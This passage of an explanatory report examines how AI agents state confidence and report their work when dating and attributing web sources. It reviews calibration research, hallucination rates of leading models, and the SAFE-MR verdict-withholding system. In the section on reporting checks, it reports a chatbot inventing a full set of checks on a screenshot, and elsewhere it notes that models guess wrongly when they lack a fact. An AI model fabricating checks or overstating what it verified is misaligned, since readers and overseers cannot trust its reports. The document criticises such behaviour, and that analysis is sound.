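Damani and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required two particular paragraphs, and removed one or both from many of the examples so that the model had to notice when its evidence was incomplete. With the new reward, its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary reward, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1 against 63.0 percent). On six kinds of test it had not been trained on, the calibration error was 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 with the ordinary one. An average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still too large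 for a reader to take the model's stated confidence literally.

Researchers have since varied the method. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a form of the Brier score to fine-tune a model's statements of confidence, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

Searching for evidence seems to make calibration harder. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds this problem in small agents that use tools to gather evidence, such as web search, rather than to verify a result. In *DualStake* (2026), Xu, Liang and colleagues tested small research agents on eight sets of factual questions, with Wikipedia as the only source. They asked each agent for its confidence after its last search and again after its answer. The earlier figure was better calibrated in all four models they compared. An agent may be poor at judging a confident sentence it has just written, so a developer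 could record its confidence before it starts writing.

Xu and colleagues then trained agents to make both figures more accurate. The table shows averages for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 0.518 | 0.552 | 0.497 |
| The same, with confidence rescaled afterwards | 0.151 | 0.538 | 0.249 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.188 | 0.682 | 0.258 |
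| DualStake | 0.178 | 0.712 | 0.220 |

Rescaling had the lowest calibration error, but its AUC shows that its confidence figures hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is about what an agent would get by stating 50 percent every time. DualStake was best at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, DualStake's reward doesn't encourage a model to state its true confidence. The model gains its stated confidence if the answer is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong, with confidence limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. For an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.2 times the stated confidence, so the model does best by stating 90 percent. That is the same overconfidence that scored 0.33 in the example above. Xu and colleagues drew on proper scoring rules for this design, but the reward isn't a proper scoring rule. It mainly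 teaches a model to sort its answers into a confident group and a doubtful one.

Confidence is even harder to calibrate on longer tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks stated 77 percent confidence on average but succeeded 31 percent of the time. By the end their confidence had fallen to 65 percent, which was still far too high. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier calibration training targeted single answers, not an agent's eventual success on a long task.

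None of these studies tested confidence in the date or author of a web page. Before having an agent report confidence as percentages, a developer should compare them with how often it is right on a few hundred sources of known origin. Until then, a date range and the reason for it are more informative than a percentage.

### How often leading models guess

A model that doesn't know an answer can admit it or guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often models guess wrong when they don't know. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50 percent therefore means that half of those responses were wrong answers, not that half of all the model's answers were wrong.

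In late October 2026, the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It was 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

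We can use the company's other published scores to work out what these rates mean for a reader. The figures below are rounded, and the last column leaves out partial answers.

| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Share right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 93% |
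| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered the most questions correctly of the three, but about one in five of its answers was wrong. Argon answered far fewer correctly but was rarely wrong when it did answer. Argon's behaviour is safer for naming a photographer or dating a document, because the reader usually can't quickly spot a wrong name.

The test measures what models can recall, so it doesn't show how often an agent guesses after an unsuccessful search. But a model could fill in a fact such as a year or a photographer's name from memory when the search has found nothing.

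Hallucination rates are comparable only if they come from the same test. Fortune (2026) used archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra to show that the company's figure changed on the day of release. It was 4.2 percent in the copies from 2:23 pm to 3:11 pm and 2 percent in the copy from 5:20 pm. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. Both figures are far below Artificial Analysis's 50 percent for the same model, and quoting any of the three without naming the test would mislead readers.

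### SAFE-MR: withholding a verdict

A model's confidence in its verdict and the strength of the evidence it has found are different things. A model may be 95 percent sure that a caption is false because the post resembles other false posts, although no page it has found mentions the picture. Ni (2026), in *SAFE-MR*, describes a system that scores the two separately. SAFE-MR works as follows:

1. A vision-language model divides the post into as many as six claims, such as the event, the place and the date, and marks those that matter to its meaning.
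2. The system retrieves evidence and groups reports that copy one another.
3. It judges whether each piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is irrelevant.
4. It estimates the probability that the caption is false and, separately, the probability that the evidence is sufficient to decide.
5. It gives a verdict only if the evidence score is at least 0.52 and the verdict is about 93 percent certain or more. Otherwise it withholds one.

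Ni illustrates the aim with an aerial photograph of a flood and an invented caption that places it in "City A" in 2025. If the system finds only a news report of a flood in City A, it should withhold a verdict, because nothing in the report concerns this photograph. But the record of Japan's mapping agency shows that the agency took the pictures in Mabi, Japan, on 9 July 2018, and that date alone refutes the caption. One decisive contradiction can refute a caption, but the system needs evidence for every claim that matters before it supports one.

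During training, Ni altered the evidence without changing whether each caption was true. Removing all the decisive evidence should lower the evidence score, and adding an irrelevant page should not affect it.

For the main test of withholding, Ni prepared nine versions of the evidence for each of 600 posts. Some had missing pages, added irrelevant pages or conflicting reports. The table shows each method's error rate when it kept only the verdicts it ranked as safest.

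| How the system chose which verdicts to withhold | Errors when it kept 80% | Errors when it kept 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence in the verdict | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| A separately trained selector | 11.5% | 7.5% |
| SAFE-MR | 8.5% | 5.5% |

Rescaling the confidence figures brought them closer to the real success rate but did not change the error rate, because the verdicts stayed in the same order and the same ones were withheld. Training on whether the evidence was sufficient mattered much more. Without it, SAFE-MR chose which verdicts to withhold no better than the simplest method did, although the verdicts themselves were only slightly worse.

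The reported figures are hard to reconcile, though. Averaged over the nine versions, SAFE-MR was wrong in about 22 percent of cases when it had to judge all of them. If it was wrong in only 8.5 percent of the safest four-fifths, it must have been wrong in about 75 percent of the remaining fifth. The same calculation for the simplest method gives an error rate of about 86 percent. Both rates are worse than random guessing, which would be wrong about half the time because there are only two possible verdicts. Unless there is an explanation the paper doesn't give, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

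Ni acknowledges other limits. Two annotators reviewed some of the same cases and disagreed in 18 percent of them about whether the evidence was sufficient. The artificially damaged evidence may not resemble what a real search returns. The error rates come from ranking the verdicts, not from applying the two thresholds, so they don't show how often the finished system would decline to answer.

Separating the verdict from the evidence is sensible whatever the exact numbers are. It would let an agent report "the caption is probably false, but I found no page that identifies the picture", which it couldn't convey with a single confidence figure.

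### Reporting the checks honestly

An agent can state its confidence honestly and still mislead readers if it misreports the work behind that statement. The clearest example is the chatbot that made up a full set of checks on a screenshot. An agent should therefore list the checks it ran, those that failed and those it didn't attempt. These categories are easy to confuse, as the table shows.

| What happened | Accurate report | Overstatement |
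|---|---|---|
| Two reverse image searches returned no older copy | "Two searches found no earlier copy" | "This is the original" |
| The oldest copy found is from 2013 | "The text existed by 2013" | "The text was written in 2013" |
| The page would not load, so the agent used the search snippet | "I could not open the page and relied on an extract" | A normal citation |
| The agent had no tool for reading metadata | "I did not check the metadata" | "The file has no metadata" |
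| The archive returned an error | "The archive check failed" | "There are no archived copies" |

An agent should call a picture the original only on positive evidence, such as confirmation from the photographer or the agency's own record. The first overstatement is the most tempting because "original" seems to follow when a search finds nothing older, but such searches often miss older copies.

Software can fill in the list of checks from the log of tool calls, including the time of each call and any error message, so the model only has to write what the results mean. First Draft similarly says reporters should be "forthright about what we know and what we don't know".

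Two developers have published similar general standards. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have, and to be honest about what they did and didn't do. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

Both documents describe needless doubt and false confidence as faults. OpenAI's ranking is easier to turn into a test score, while Anthropic's reference to what the model did applies directly to a list of checks. Leading models from both companies had guessing rates of 50 to 59 percent, which suggests that current models often fall short of these standards when they lack the relevant fact.

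### Do caveats bury the answer?

A user who asks whether a footbridge is open doesn't want a page about archive captures. If every answer comes with a long list of doubts, readers may skip the list and miss the one that matters. Putting the same caveat on every answer, such as a reminder that AI can make mistakes, doesn't help readers decide which answers to check, and neither does stating 60 percent confidence every time.

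The available evidence suggests that short, specific caveats do more good than harm. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers, mainly because they accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

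Caveats also need not reduce trust much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. A numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. This result favours writing "between 6 and 21 September" over "probably September".

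These studies tested brief expressions of doubt, so they don't show that readers would benefit from a detailed account of every source. The agent can give the answer first, followed by a caveat only if it could change what the reader does. Other details can go in a provenance note that opens when the reader selects the citation.

### A provenance note in two versions

Suppose an agent has found the Callow Mill page and an archived copy of the council's notice, but no report of the later repair. A poor note on the page might read:

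> Local news report, 14 March 2026. Likely reliable. Photograph verified as original. Confidence: 90%.

The note accepts the displayed date, turns an unsuccessful image search into proof of originality, and gives a confidence figure without stating what it applies to. With the same evidence, the agent could begin its answer: "I could not establish whether the footbridge is open today. The council closed it in September 2011, and a news page dated March 2026 repeats that old notice as if it were new." The note behind the citation would then give the details:

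| Item | Good version |
|---|---|
| Date of the page | The page displays 14 March 2026. I could not confirm when it went online. |
| Date of the text | [2011-09-06..2011-09-21]. The text mentions an inspection on 6 September 2011, and a web archive saved the council's notice on 21 September 2011. |
| Author of the text | Callow Mill council, which published the same wording. The notice names no individual. The reporter named on the news page did not write it. |
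| Photograph | Photographer, date and place unknown. It probably shows another bridge, because the railings differ from those in the council's own pictures. |
| Authenticity | The wording matches the council's notice. The page is not a genuine report from 2026. |
| Checks completed | Opened both pages and compared their text; ran two reverse image searches, which found no earlier copy of the photograph. |
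| Checks that failed | The archive returned an error for the news site. |
| Checks not attempted | Photograph's metadata (no suitable tool); contacting the council. |
| What the source supports | The council had closed the footbridge by 21 September 2011. It does not show whether the footbridge is closed now. |
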